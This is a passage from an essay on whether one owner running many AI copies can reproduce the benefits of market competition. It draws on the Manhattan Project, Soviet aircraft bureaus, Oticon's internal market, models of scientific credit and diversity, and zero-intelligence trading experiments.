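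All this assumes that the owner already has a list of approaches and a fair idea of their chances. In Kirzner's terms this is search, and an approach that nobody has listed gets no team. All this also assumes that the approaches fail independently. Sending AI copies in different directions will not help much if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption. Suppose each of three teams has an 80% chance of doing its own part well, but all of them rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. Each team then has a 40% chance of success. If they failed independently, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 78%, but with the shared assumption it is just under 50%, and no number of extra teams can raise it above 50%.

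### Five routes to the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, followed this strategy on an enormous scale. By the spring of 1942 its scientists had five candidate methods for producing fissile material for a bomb, three for uranium and two for plutonium. The government had set the goal of having a bomb before Germany did, and committees of scientists and officials judged the methods. In May the research leaders could not say which method would be quickest, so they recommended pursuing all five.

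That November the project abandoned one of the uranium methods and kept one of the plutonium methods only as a reserve. The scientists who lost were disappointed, but they had no money of their own in the work and had plenty of other war research to do. Nobody could argue with the test, because it was simply whether a plant produced enough material.

The Navy, meanwhile, was interested in nuclear power for submarines and had been developing another method of enriching uranium under the physicist Philip Abelson. His team was largely cut off from the Manhattan Project. In 1944 both of the project's own uranium plants were in difficulty, and its director, General Leslie Groves, had a plant built to use the Navy's method. One plant then further enriched what another had produced, which made the competing methods more useful together than any of them was alone.

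The Manhattan Project is good evidence that one owner can run parallel teams and choose among them. However, the Navy's method survived because somebody with a separate budget and a different purpose paid for it, even though the same government owned both programmes. A single owner can arrange separate budgets, but the project benefited from this one without planning it.

### The Soviet design bureaus

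The Soviet state owned every aircraft factory, yet its designers worked in competing bureaus, usually named after their chiefs, such as Tupolev, Yakovlev and Sukhoi. Acquisition Talk's *Was the Soviet aircraft industry marked by profit-motive capitalism?* (2021) quotes the analyst Arthur Alexander, who described the system to the US Senate in 1971. The bureaus answered to a single ministry but ran their own affairs. Their staff received rewards when an aircraft went into production, and the ministry had dissolved some bureaus after repeated failed proposals. Alexander found it ironic that this resembled profit-driven capitalism. Aviation Week (1958) had also reported intense competition and large rewards, and added that the final contest between designs did not take place on paper.

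In 1945, for example, Stalin ordered a jet fighter built around a copy of a German engine. According to AirVectors, an aviation history site, the state ordered prototypes from the Mikoyan, Yakovlev and Lavochkin bureaus. Lavochkin's entry lost, but his bureau went on designing fighters. One owner, the state, set the requirement, paid for the attempts and picked the winner, much as Nelson recommended.

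The state had found it harder to organise research on the jet engine itself, because nobody in the 1930s knew whether one would work. In *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions*, Harrison (2004) used newly opened archives to trace 18 major jet and rocket projects for aircraft at about 15 establishments between 1932 and 1946. The Red Army paid for much of the work, industrial ministries usually owned the institutes, and Stalin could overrule everyone. But the officials did not know what to ask for, so designers proposed the projects and also had to find backers for them.

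Arkhip Lyulka, who later built the first successful Soviet jet engine, began working on the idea in Kharkov in 1936. His superiors refused to support it and sent him to Moscow, where another designer helped him get a little money. In 1938 he got a meeting with the minister for the defence industry, who offered him facilities in Leningrad. When the air force did not sponsor him as he had expected, he wrote to the prime minister, and at the end of 1939 he received proper funding. The government shelved his engine after the German invasion in 1941 and backed a rocket fighter, which ended in catastrophe in early 1943. By then Lyulka had written to Stalin and got permission to resume work.

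Lyulka needed permission, but he could ask for it in several places. That helped make up for the lack of independent owners, as did some disobedience. Harrison repeats a story about young physicists in Leningrad whose institute was under pressure to do more practical work. Their director gave them a laboratory anyway and put a "Stockroom" sign on the door, and the party inspectors walked past it.

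Expert committees in market economies could be just as discouraging. In June 1940 the US National Academy of Sciences declared the jet engine technically infeasible. A jet aircraft built by the private manufacturer Ernst Heinkel had flown in Germany the year before. Heinkel had hidden the project from the air ministry until the first test flight. This strongly supports the Austrian point about permission. A single owner would have to let its teams do as Heinkel did and spend money on things it has not approved.

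The Soviet state was also slow to stop weak projects. Suppose a project costs 12 in two instalments of 6, and after the first the owner learns that it will yield only 8. It is then worth spending another 6 to get 8, even though the project was not worth starting. Designers who understand this will promise too much to get the first instalment. Harrison found that funded projects usually kept their funding until the authorities lost patience with the whole field.

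Losing could be dangerous under Stalin. In 1937 and 1938 the secret police arrested leading figures at the main jet propulsion institute. They shot Georgy Langemak, a colleague of the director who had developed the Katyusha rocket launcher, and sent Sergei Korolev, later the chief designer of Soviet space rockets, to a labour camp. Korneev, the head of a rival bureau, had denounced the institute's director to Stalin. His own bureau lost its funding in 1939 after three years without results, and the police arrested him too. Politics as well as impatience with failure drove these arrests, so they are weak evidence of how a saner owner would treat losing teams. But they show that rivals who cannot take each other's customers may still compete for the owner's favour, and that this competition need not produce better engines.

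Soviet results in jet propulsion were modest. British and German designers solved the main problems first, and the earliest Soviet jets flew with copies of German engines. Lyulka's own engine did not power an aircraft until 1947. But the Soviet effort was tiny. Harrison puts its cost at no more than about $10 million, against $2 billion each for the Manhattan Project and the German V-2 rocket. Comparing results alone would therefore be unfair to the bureaus.

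The Soviet state, which owned the bureaus, also had foreign rivals. The bureaus' designers read foreign journals and used every sign of German or American progress to argue for more money. When they found none, they argued that the foreigners must be working in secret. Rivalry with other states gave the Soviet state an outside standard for testing the bureaus' work and a reason to take that test seriously.

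### Kornai's list of innovations

For *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010), the Hungarian economist János Kornai listed the revolutionary new products of the modern age, such as the computer and the mobile phone, and noted whether each was first brought into use under capitalism or socialism. He counted only civilian products, leaving out military and space technology. By his count, all of them came from capitalism, while the new products that came from socialism were military at most.

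Kornai's explanation resembles the Austrian one. Planners allowed little experimentation, gave successful innovators little reward, and left hardly any money outside the plan for unexpected ideas. Customers in a socialist economy also queued for whatever the factories made, so factories did not need to improve their goods to sell them. Capitalist firms usually had more to sell than people wanted to buy, so they had to compete for customers.

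Kornai's critics object that his list gives too little credit to governments. The internet grew out of American military research, and a count that starts with the civilian product gives the market credit for work that a state paid for. This is a good point, but it doesn't improve the socialist economies' record, because their military research led to few civilian products. Kornai also had to decide which products were revolutionary, and someone with different interests might have chosen others.

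The capitalist world was also larger and richer, so it would have led in any fair count, but size alone is unlikely to explain why none of the products came from socialist countries. If those countries had a tenth of the world's ability to innovate, and so a one-in-ten chance of producing each of 50 products, they would have produced none of them only about once in 200 times. The general conclusion also doesn't depend on Kornai's list. *Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies* describes the Western literature on the drag on innovation in these countries as vast and largely uncontroversial, and notes that Soviet and East European scholars had begun to say much the same.

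The military exception matters most for the question of a single owner. The same state owned the fighter factories and the radio factories, so state ownership alone cannot explain why the fighter factories did so much better. The arms industry had rival bureaus, demanding tests and foreign competitors, all of which fit the weak reading. But it also had priority for talent and materials, which may explain part of the difference.

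But the strong reading can explain the exception too. Everyone agreed that a fighter should fly faster and higher, so the state could specify what it wanted before anyone built one. It could not have done this for a product whose uses people discovered only after buying it. Rival teams can therefore serve an owner's known aims well without helping the owner find new ones.

### Oticon's internal market

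Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids, tried to create a market inside the company. Its share of the world market had fallen from 15% in 1979 to 7% in 1987. Most of its managers and developers had expected in-ear hearing aids to fail commercially, but customers wanted them. *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* (Foss, 2001) describes what happened when a new chief executive, Lars Kolind, reorganised the head office in August 1991.

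Kolind abolished the departments and called the result the "spaghetti organization". Any employee could propose a project, advertise it on an electronic noticeboard and recruit colleagues, who could join as many projects as they liked. Project leaders negotiated their teams' pay. A committee of four managers, including Kolind, approved each project and reviewed it every three months. A proposal had to fit Oticon's business and show a profit over three years at a discount rate of 30%, so 100 kroner due in three years counted as about 46 today.

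At first this worked very well. Employees revived work on in-the-ear aids that the company had begun in 1979 and then shelved. By 1993 Oticon had launched 15 new products, after launching none in the last years of the old organisation, and had halved its development time. Its profit margin rose from 1.8% in 1991 to 17.9% in 1994. Kolind had already cut costs heavily, so the internal market may not explain all of the improvement, but the new products are hard to explain without it.

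The committee kept interfering. It stopped projects it had approved, moved their staff and changed its priorities, often without a written plan. In 1995 employees complained at a meeting announced as "Take shots at top management!", and from 1996 the company returned many of the project leaders' powers to managers. The new managers examined proposals more carefully at the start and then deliberately let approved projects finish.

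Foss thinks interference was the main cause of the retreat. He also considers other causes, including employees joining too many projects and teams withholding knowledge from each other because they were competing for resources, but thinks better rules could have dealt with most of these. He relies largely on other people's accounts, along with interviews of Kolind and the personnel manager. *Untangling spaghetti*, a business school case from IMD, gives a different history, in which the system worked for almost two decades but became fragmented and costly as Oticon grew, until a failed product launch and a new president brought change. The two explanations are partly compatible, since managers with more projects to pay for have more reason to interfere.

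### Why managers could not promise to leave projects alone

Foss takes up a puzzle from the economist Oliver Williamson. A large company could copy whatever a group of small companies does, and interfere only when this would improve the result. It should then never do worse than the small companies, and sometimes do better. Williamson answered that nobody can believe a promise to interfere only for good reasons.

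Suppose an engineer will work evenings and weekends on a project only if she expects a bonus of more than 10 for it. The extra work gives the project an even chance of success, and success would bring her a bonus of 30. Her expected bonus is therefore 15, and she does the work. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that managers will cancel the project before it finishes, her expected bonus falls to 9, and she doesn't do the work. The managers would like to promise her that they won't interfere, but once she has done the work, they will still gain by cancelling a project that looks bad and using its staff elsewhere. She knows this, and no court will enforce the promise, because the owner can take back an employee's right to decide.

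An independent firm does not have this problem in the same form. A rival whose project looks more promising cannot shut down the firm's project, although the firm's customers may refuse its product and its bank may refuse it a loan.

Soviet designers had even less reason to trust their owner, the state, which could take away their money, homes or freedom. Harrison argues that they worked hard anyway partly because they wanted to be known as the first to solve a problem, and the state could not easily confiscate that reputation. By 1944 foreigners had solved the main problems of jet propulsion, so there was less reputation to win. The state then offered chief designers prizes of up to 700,000 rubles and a luxury car.

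Foss suggests two ways for managers to make their promises believable. They can limit what they know about a project, so that they are less tempted to meddle, or they can ensure that interfering would harm them, for instance by announcing a policy so publicly that breaking it would embarrass them. Foss argues that extra layers of management can help with both, which would explain why managers interfered less under Oticon's more traditional organisation than under its earlier internal market.

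### Whether copies would escape the problem

AI copies that share their owner's goals would avoid the motivational part of the problem. Such a copy has no bonus to lose, so the risk of cancellation does not make it work less. It also has no reason to lobby a committee or withhold results from other teams. These problems would return if the copies cared about their own projects.

When Oticon's committee stopped a project, it discouraged the staff and ended an attempt that might have succeeded. Shared goals remove only the discouragement. They may even lead to more projects being closed too early, because an instance that has read the same notes as the committee and judges them the same way will usually agree that its own project should stop. Some of Oticon's engineers seem to have carried on unofficially with projects that the old management did not believe in, and Lyulka went over the heads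 of everyone who refused him. They were stubborn partly because they cared about their own ideas more than their superiors did.

An owner could try to replace this stubbornness with a rule. Each team of instances might keep its computing budget until a fixed date, and nobody outside the team could see its results before then. This is Foss's remedy of deliberate ignorance, and it is easier to apply to software than to employees who talk to each other. But whoever makes the rule can also suspend it when another team reports something exciting. Oticon's managers changed their ways after 1995 because they had lost their staff's goodwill by breaking promises. If instances work just as hard after a broken promise, their owner has no such reason to keep the next one.

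## Scientists racing for credit

Soviet jet designers worked partly for the reputation of being first, and scientists everywhere compete for the same reward. They don't compete for customers and seldom risk their own money, but only one can be first. Several philosophers have built mathematical models to find out whether this rivalry makes a research community spread its efforts better. These models help in judging a single owner because we can use them to compare what rivals do with what a planner in charge of everyone would do.

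### Kitcher's two communities

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a morning in 1787 when the evidence favours the old phlogiston theory of burning over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston in the morning and switch to the new chemistry soon after noon. Each is being reasonable, but with the evidence so evenly balanced, the community would do better to keep some people on each theory.

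Kitcher thought the same could hold even when one theory is clearly behind. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move a continent. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift, and the community was better off for it.

Kitcher then compared two communities of chemists who want to know the structure of the same molecule and can use either of two methods. In the first, everyone uses the method more likely to work, so nobody tries the other. In the second, the chemists are "ruthless egoists" who want the prize for finding the structure. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize. Each chemist's chance therefore falls as more people use the same method, so some move to the less promising one.

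A unified AI population could easily behave like the first community, since its instances tend to agree.

### Ten researchers and two methods

Kitcher's argument is easy to check with numbers. Suppose ten researchers can use method A or method B, and only one of the methods can be right. With n researchers on A and m on B, the chances of success are

A: 0.6 × (1 − e^(−0.5n))

B: 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.5m)).

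The 0.6 and 0.3 are the chances of success each method would have with unlimited staff. The rest of each formula makes each extra researcher add less to that chance than the one before. Because at most one method can succeed, the community's chance of success is the sum of the two. Each researcher's expected credit is their method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it.

| On A | On B | A succeeds | B succeeds | Either succeeds | Credit for each on A | Credit for each on B |
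|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.596 | 0 | 0.596 | 0.060 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.593 | 0.118 | 0.711 | 0.066 | 0.118 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.589 | 0.190 | 0.779 | 0.074 | 0.095 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.582 | 0.233 | 0.815 | 0.083 | 0.078 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.570 | 0.259 | 0.830 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.551 | 0.275 | 0.826 | 0.110 | 0.055 |

If all ten join A, the community succeeds with a chance of 0.596. The credit-seekers do not stay there:

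1. With all ten on A, each expects 0.060. Anyone who moves to B alone expects 0.118, so somebody moves.
2. With nine on A, each expects 0.066, and a second person on B would expect 0.095. Another moves.
3. With eight on A, each expects 0.074, and a third person on B would expect 0.078. Another moves.
4. With seven on A, each expects 0.083, and a fourth person on B would expect only 0.065. Nobody else leaves A. The three on B expect 0.078 each and would get 0.074 by going back, so they stay too.

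The rivals settle with seven people on A and three on B, for a total chance of success of 0.815. A planner who knows both formulas would move one more person from A to B. This lowers A's chance by 0.012 and raises B's by 0.026, bringing the total to 0.830. Moving a fifth person to B would lower A's chance by 0.019 and raise B's by only 0.016, so the planner stops at six and four.

The rivals fall slightly short because credit does not match contribution. The seventh researcher on A adds only 0.012 to A's chance of success but expects 0.083 in credit, most of which would otherwise go to the other six. A planner has no reason to care who gets the credit. A unified population could therefore match or beat the rivals here, provided it knows the formulas and has thought of method B.

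The planner's advantage is even larger when a method needs several people to make much progress. Kitcher also considered methods whose chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off as people join. Suppose five people are enough to give either method its full chance, but one person working alone on B has a chance of only 0.031. With all ten on A, each person's expected credit is 0.060, so nobody switches, and the community's chance of success stays at 0.6. A planner would assign five people to each method and raise it to 0.9. Kitcher's remedy for the rivals is a laboratory director who can move a whole group. If three people switched together, each would expect 0.065, and the community's chance would rise to 0.794.

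### Credit for being first

In the example, the answer can be found only once, but often two methods could both work. Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of working and B, independently, has a 0.3 chance. If the community needs only one success, B helps only when A fails, so it adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the chance of success. Researchers who earned credit for every success, even unneeded ones, would favor B too much.

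Science gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, even if somebody else was a week behind. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defended this custom as a way of allocating researchers among projects. The rule suits cases in which a second success adds little, because it doesn't reward one. Strevens compared it with a scheme that rewards researchers for what they add to their own project's chance of success. He found that the priority rule draws more researchers to the more promising project, bringing the split closer to the best one.

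The race has harms that these models leave out. *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2019) simulates scientists who can make their results more reliable by collecting larger samples, but who risk someone else publishing first while they do. Over many generations the population moves towards small samples, and its findings become less reliable. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that giving second finishers little or no credit discourages scientists from repeating experiments to check the results. A unified population has an advantage on both counts, because no instance loses anything by taking longer or by checking another's work.

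### What the planner has to know

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, object that Kitcher's and Strevens's models assume scientists know too much. Every scientist in those models knows how many people are working on each project and how each project's chances of success depend on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier project and a harder one, and varied how many colleagues each could see. With full information, most chose the harder project, which was the right division for a group that large. When they could see fewer colleagues, they could not tell how crowded the easier project was, so more of them chose it, until none worked on the harder one.

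A unified population also has the advantage here, because a shared record can show what every instance is doing. It has no such advantage in estimating each project's chances of success. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that those chances are objective facts, since a method either rests on sound assumptions or does not. They regard the probabilities as bets a community is willing to take. When they gave the 500 scientists in their model differing beliefs about how easy each project was, up to about 12% ended up on the wrong project.

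A planner can still do well with mistaken estimates. In the example with ten researchers, suppose everyone believes that B's chance of success could never exceed 0.02, when the true limit is 0.3. A planner would still send two people to B, because the ninth and tenth researchers add so little to A, and the true chance of success would be 0.779. Rivals with the same belief would all stay on A, because each would expect a 0.008 chance of credit from moving to B alone, compared with 0.060 from staying. Their chance of success would be 0.596.

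But rivals usually hold different beliefs. A researcher would leave A for an empty B if she thought B's limit was above about 0.15, and her move alone would raise the community's chance to 0.711. So a planner does better than rivals when everyone makes the same error, but rivals benefit when at least one of them avoids it. If nobody in the unified population has thought of B, B gets no researchers, just as an unlisted approach got no team in Nelson's model.

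### Sharing fewer results

Scientists can divide their work better when they know which project everyone has chosen, but knowing everyone's results may do harm. Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. In some settings, a community was more likely to reach the right conclusion when its members saw fewer of each other's results, though it took longer to get there.

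This happens because researchers stop collecting evidence about a method once they abandon it. Suppose an established drug cures 50% of patients and a new one really cures 60%. Ten clinics each try the new drug on ten patients, and a clinic goes back to the old drug if fewer than half recover. A clinic that looks only at its own patients has about a 17% chance of giving up the better drug. If the clinics pool their results and decide together, the chance falls to 1.7%.

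Pooling results is clearly better for a clinic that wants to avoid a mistake. But when the pooled results mislead, all ten clinics return to the old drug, and nobody produces the evidence that would correct the error. If the clinics decide separately, one or two will probably give up on the new drug, but the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 60 million. The others keep treating patients with it, and their results can later persuade those that gave up to try it again.

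Stubbornness can also protect a method, because a researcher who starts out believing strongly in it will keep using it after a few bad results. But researchers who are both stubborn and poorly informed may never agree on the better method, so the community needs disagreement that lasts for a while and then ends.

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner tested how far Zollman's result depends on the model's settings (*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, 2016). They found that sharing less helps mainly when learning is hard, because there are few researchers, the samples are small and the methods differ little. They call reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". In the clinic example, if each clinic treated 100 patients instead of ten, the chance that the pooled results would mislead them would be less than one in a billion.

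A million AI instances can often run enough tests to make this kind of accident very unlikely. The danger remains for ideas that are expensive to test, because the only evidence may be one or two failures. An owner could deal with this by continuing to fund a few trials of methods that look worse, without hiding any results.

More recent models also find effects in both directions. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) models people who act in turn, each after seeing what some of the earlier people did. People who see few earlier choices rely more on their own evidence, so their choices reveal more to those who follow. But when someone goes against a long run of earlier choices she has seen, later people can infer that she had strong evidence, which favours letting everyone see everything. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) models voters who discuss a question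 before they vote. Making the average voter more competent does not necessarily make the majority more accurate if it also makes votes more alike.

Shared knowledge can even increase variation if researchers use it to avoid repeating each other's approaches. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists exploring a hilly surface, where each position is a research approach and its height is the importance of what that approach reveals. Followers, who were drawn to what others had found, did worse than scientists who ignored everyone else. "Mavericks", who avoided approaches that others had taken, did far better than either.

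Mavericks, who deliberately seek new approaches, need to know what others have tried, so a shared memory would help AI copies play this role. The copies would need only an instruction to try something different, not a rival. In 2015, J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson disputed the result, arguing that deliberately seeking new approaches is not always the best strategy. The best strategy depends on the problem. If the best approach is very similar to one already tried, a searcher who avoids similar approaches will miss it.

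### Diversity against ability

The researchers in all these models start with similar abilities. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page asked whether a team of varied problem solvers could beat a team of the best ones, in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004).

In Hong and Page's simulation, searchers look for a high number on a large ring where each position has a random number. Each searcher has three step lengths. A searcher with steps of 1, 4 and 9 who stands at position 100 checks positions 101, 104 and 109, moves if she finds a higher number, and stops when none of her steps leads to one. In a team, the next member continues from where she stopped. Hong and Page tested every searcher alone, then formed one team from the best and another at random. The random team usually did slightly better, because the best searchers had similar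 steps and got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. Its main assumptions are that no searcher always finds the best solution, but that at least one type of searcher can improve on any solution other than the best. They draw a pool of searchers at random from the available types, with repeats allowed. If the pool is large enough, it contains many searchers of the best type, so the team of the best consists entirely of copies of one searcher. The copies all stop at the same point, so the team does no better than a single member. A random team of the same size, if it is large enough, contains every type needed to keep improving the solution until the team reaches the best one.

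The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this work in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found a gap in the proof and argued that, even with the gap repaired, the theorem would establish very little because its assumptions nearly amount to its conclusion. She also argued that the simulation shows the benefit of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about, rather than the benefit of diversity.

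Daniel Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) that a modest extra assumption closes the gap. Daniel Singer answered the point about randomness in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), arguing that the random teams did well because random selection happened to make them diverse. Patrick Grim and colleagues found a more serious limit in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). On a ring of random numbers, skill at one problem is little evidence of skill at the next. When they made the numbers vary more smoothly, so that expertise carried over between problems, teams of the best searchers could beat the random teams.

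Thompson is right that the theorem's conclusion is close to its assumptions, and the theorem gives no general reason to prefer varied teams to able ones. But its losing team consists of copies, which makes it more relevant to AI than to most human groups. Real AI instances vary more than these copies because their instructions differ and they choose their words partly at random. How much this variation helps has to be tested on actual models.

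### Rivals who use the same model

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studied rival producers whose AI models may be identical. Each producer uses its model to make one of many possible products. A product has a fixed value if only one producer makes it, and each producer gets less if several do. Producers can make unusual products more likely by changing their instructions or the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is. But they cannot change how the model ranks the products, so it never makes a lower-ranked product more often than a higher-ranked one.

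Suppose two producers can make a product worth 3 or one worth 2, and they split the value equally if they make the same one. A single producer would always choose the product worth 3. If the other producer makes that product with probability p, then

the product worth 3 yields 3 × (1 − p/2), and

the product worth 2 yields 2 × (1 − (1 − p)/2) = 1 + p.

These are equal when p = 0.8, so each producer makes the less valuable product a fifth of the time. Their average total value, counting each kind of product only once, is 3 × (1 − 0.2²) + 2 × (1 − 0.8²) = 3.6. If both lowered p to 0.6, the total would be 3.8. Raghavan proved that this pattern is general. Rivals who choose with the same probabilities never vary their output more than would be best for everyone together, although more rivals or larger penalties for similarity make it more varied.

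A single owner could get the extra variety by scoring an instance only when its answer is unique. The two products then yield 3 × (1 − p) and 2p, where p is the chance that the other instance picks the first product, and these are equal at p = 0.6. In this model, competition among one owner's instances can therefore beat ordinary competition between separate owners. An owner who already knew of both products could do better by ordering one of each, for a total of 5, so the contest is useful when the owner cannot list the alternatives in advance.

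Raghavan tested the theory with the word game Scattergories. Players get a letter and a category, such as S and fish, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. If everyone thinks of "salmon", then "snapper" is a better choice. He gave 25 such prompts to six small language models, sampled thousands of answers from each model, and had a seventh model check them. He then simulated games with up to 15 players, mostly under a milder rule that split the point among players with the same answer.

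When all the players used the same model, more players generally meant higher temperatures and so more varied answers, though still less varied than would have been best for the group. Competition also changed which model was best. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. With more players, Phi-3.5 did better because it had many valid answers to draw on. Llama's answers also became more varied at high temperatures, but mainly because more of them were wrong.

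Raghavan also compared 33 combinations of instructions and temperature for each model. Some instructions asked for creative answers that nobody else would think of. A standard program for grouping similar items still put every combination with the others from the same model. Changing the instructions affected preferences much less than switching models did.

The experiment used small models, far weaker than those of 2026, and its instructions did not include long examples or personal histories, which might have made more difference. A word game is also an easy case, because the valid answers are already in a dictionary. Still, the experiment separates the effect of rival owners from the effect of different models, which usually occur together. Rivals who shared a model explored more of its answers, but they were still choosing from largely the same list. When Raghavan let players choose between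 two models, even the weaker one attracted some users once there were enough players, because it gave valid answers that the stronger one seldom gave. A single owner could get the same benefit by running some instances on a second model, but the population would then no longer share all its weights.

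## Markets made of programs

An owner who wants AI instances to compete can score their answers against each other. The owner can also give each instance an account and let them trade in a simulated market, where every trader is a program the owner controls. In some simulated markets, trading determines the prices of goods whose value to each trader the owner has already fixed. In others, programs solve a problem together by paying each other for useful work.

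### Traders that bid at random

Most financial exchanges use some form of double auction. Buyers can call out bids and sellers asking prices at any time, everyone sees the offers, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an ask.

Suppose three buyers each want one unit of a good, which they value at 10, 8 and 4. Three sellers can each supply one unit, at costs of 2, 5 and 7. The group gains most, 11 in total, if the buyers at 10 and 8 trade with the sellers at 2 and 5. Any price between 5 and 7 produces these trades, because only those four then want to trade. But if the buyer at 4 buys first from the seller at 2, the other two buyers must buy from the sellers at 5 and 7, and the total gain falls to 8. The market's efficiency is then 8/11, about 73%.

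In the late 1980s Shyam Sunder taught a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. His students traded by hand, then wrote programs to trade for them, and wanted a program of his to compete against. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that he and Dhananjay Gode wrote one with a single line of code. A seller picked a random price between its cost and 200, and a buyer picked one between 0 and the good's value to it. The program had no memory and did not try to maximise anything. Yet when 12 copies of it traded, six as buyers and six as sellers, they captured about 99% of the possible gains, as the students had. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, and found many bugs but none that changed the result.

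*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) compared business students with two kinds of program that made random offers. According to *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012), the experiment covered five markets with different supply and demand, and each trader knew only its own costs or values. Programs that could trade at a loss captured about 90% of the possible gains. Those barred from making loss-making offers captured close to 99%, as did the students.

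The small example helps explain why this rule works so well. The buyer at 4 can never bid more than 4, so it can trade only with the seller at 2, and only when that seller asks a low price. Buyers with higher values can accept many more offers and usually trade first. Sunder also worked out a harder case, in which one buyer and one seller should trade but an unlimited number of others may interfere. Even there, random offers captured at least about 80% of the possible gain on average.

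Later work narrowed the result. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten showed that the random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat argued that the prices do not settle at all. In their simulations, the random traders' prices typically had a standard deviation of about 8.5 within a trading period, compared with 1.7 for human traders. Programs that learned from earlier offers and trades did about as well as the humans.

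Gjerstad and Shachat also object that Gode and Sunder described the rule against losses as a budget that the market imposes. An exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from paying more than the good is worth to her, because it has no record of that value. So the rule made the traders partly rational, and Gode and Sunder credited the market with that rationality. This is a good objection to their account of human markets, but it matters less to an owner of programs, who can build the rule in, provided each program has a figure for what the good is worth to it.

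LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, found that the result also depended on a rule that each trade cancelled all other offers, so traders who had made a poor random offer could soon make another. In simulated markets with 200 traders, average efficiency was 91% under this rule, but about 50% when offers stayed open and each trader had one chance. Good market rules can therefore make up for a lack of intelligence, but partly by giving traders many attempts.

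Traders in these markets could not offer a different good or find a cheaper way to make the one they traded. The good had no name, and one student's screen showed that her first unit would cost 34 and her second 46. Twelve copies of a program found roughly the price that such numbers implied, as Lange's board might have done by adjusting a posted price. The experiment suggests that one owner can use a market among copies to combine scattered knowledge, the subject of Hayek's 1945 paper, but it does not test his later claim that competition discovers facts nobody had.

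### Why identical copies may not trade

Gode and Sunder's copies traded because they had different costs and values. An owner might instead want copies to bet on which line of research will succeed, so the odds can serve as a forecast.

Suppose 100 copies each think a new compound has a 60% chance of working, and they can trade a contract that pays 1 if it does. Each copy would pay at most 0.60 for the contract and sell it for at least 0.60. The only price they could agree on is 0.60, and neither side gains at that price, so they have no reason to trade.

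*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves that private evidence alone may give traders no reason to trade, so the copies might not start trading even when they receive different evidence. The theorem assumes that the traders dislike risk, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have already made every trade that would benefit some of them without harming others. It also assumes that when a trade takes place, everyone knows that everyone finds it acceptable, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on.

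The proof starts from the assumption that the traders had already made every beneficial trade before the private evidence arrived. If that evidence could lead to a trade that helped somebody and hurt nobody, they could have agreed in advance to make that trade whenever such evidence appeared. That agreement would have been a beneficial trade they had not made, which contradicts the assumption.

An example adapted from Milgrom and Stokey's paper shows the reasoning from a trader's side. A test of the compound has five possible readings:

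| Reading | How often it occurs | Chance that the compound works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Copy A cannot tell reading 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Copy B cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. The true reading is 3. A knows that it is 3 or 4, and so thinks the compound has a two-in-three chance of working. B knows that it is 2 or 3, and so thinks the compound has a two-in-three chance of failing. Both seem to have a reason to bet at even odds, A on success and B on failure. But each can also work out when the other would accept:

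1. On reading 1, B would know that the compound probably works and would refuse to bet. So if A sees "1 or 2" and B accepts, the reading must be 2, and the compound probably fails. A therefore refuses whenever it sees "1 or 2".
2. On reading 5, A would know that the compound probably fails and would refuse. So if B sees "4 or 5" and A accepts, the reading must be 4, and the compound probably works. B therefore refuses whenever it sees "4 or 5".
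3. Both copies now accept only on reading 3, when the compound has an even chance of working. Neither expects to gain from the bet, and if they dislike risk even slightly, they won't make it.

People speculate far more than this theorem predicts. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes traders can already calculate the equilibrium price, and so leaves out how prices form. That is a serious problem for using the theorem to describe a stock market. But copies of one model probably come closer to its assumptions than people do, because they tend to interpret evidence in the same way and can predict each other's reasoning. The theorem still allows them to trade for other reasons. For example, a copy with spare computing time could sell it to one with an urgent task.

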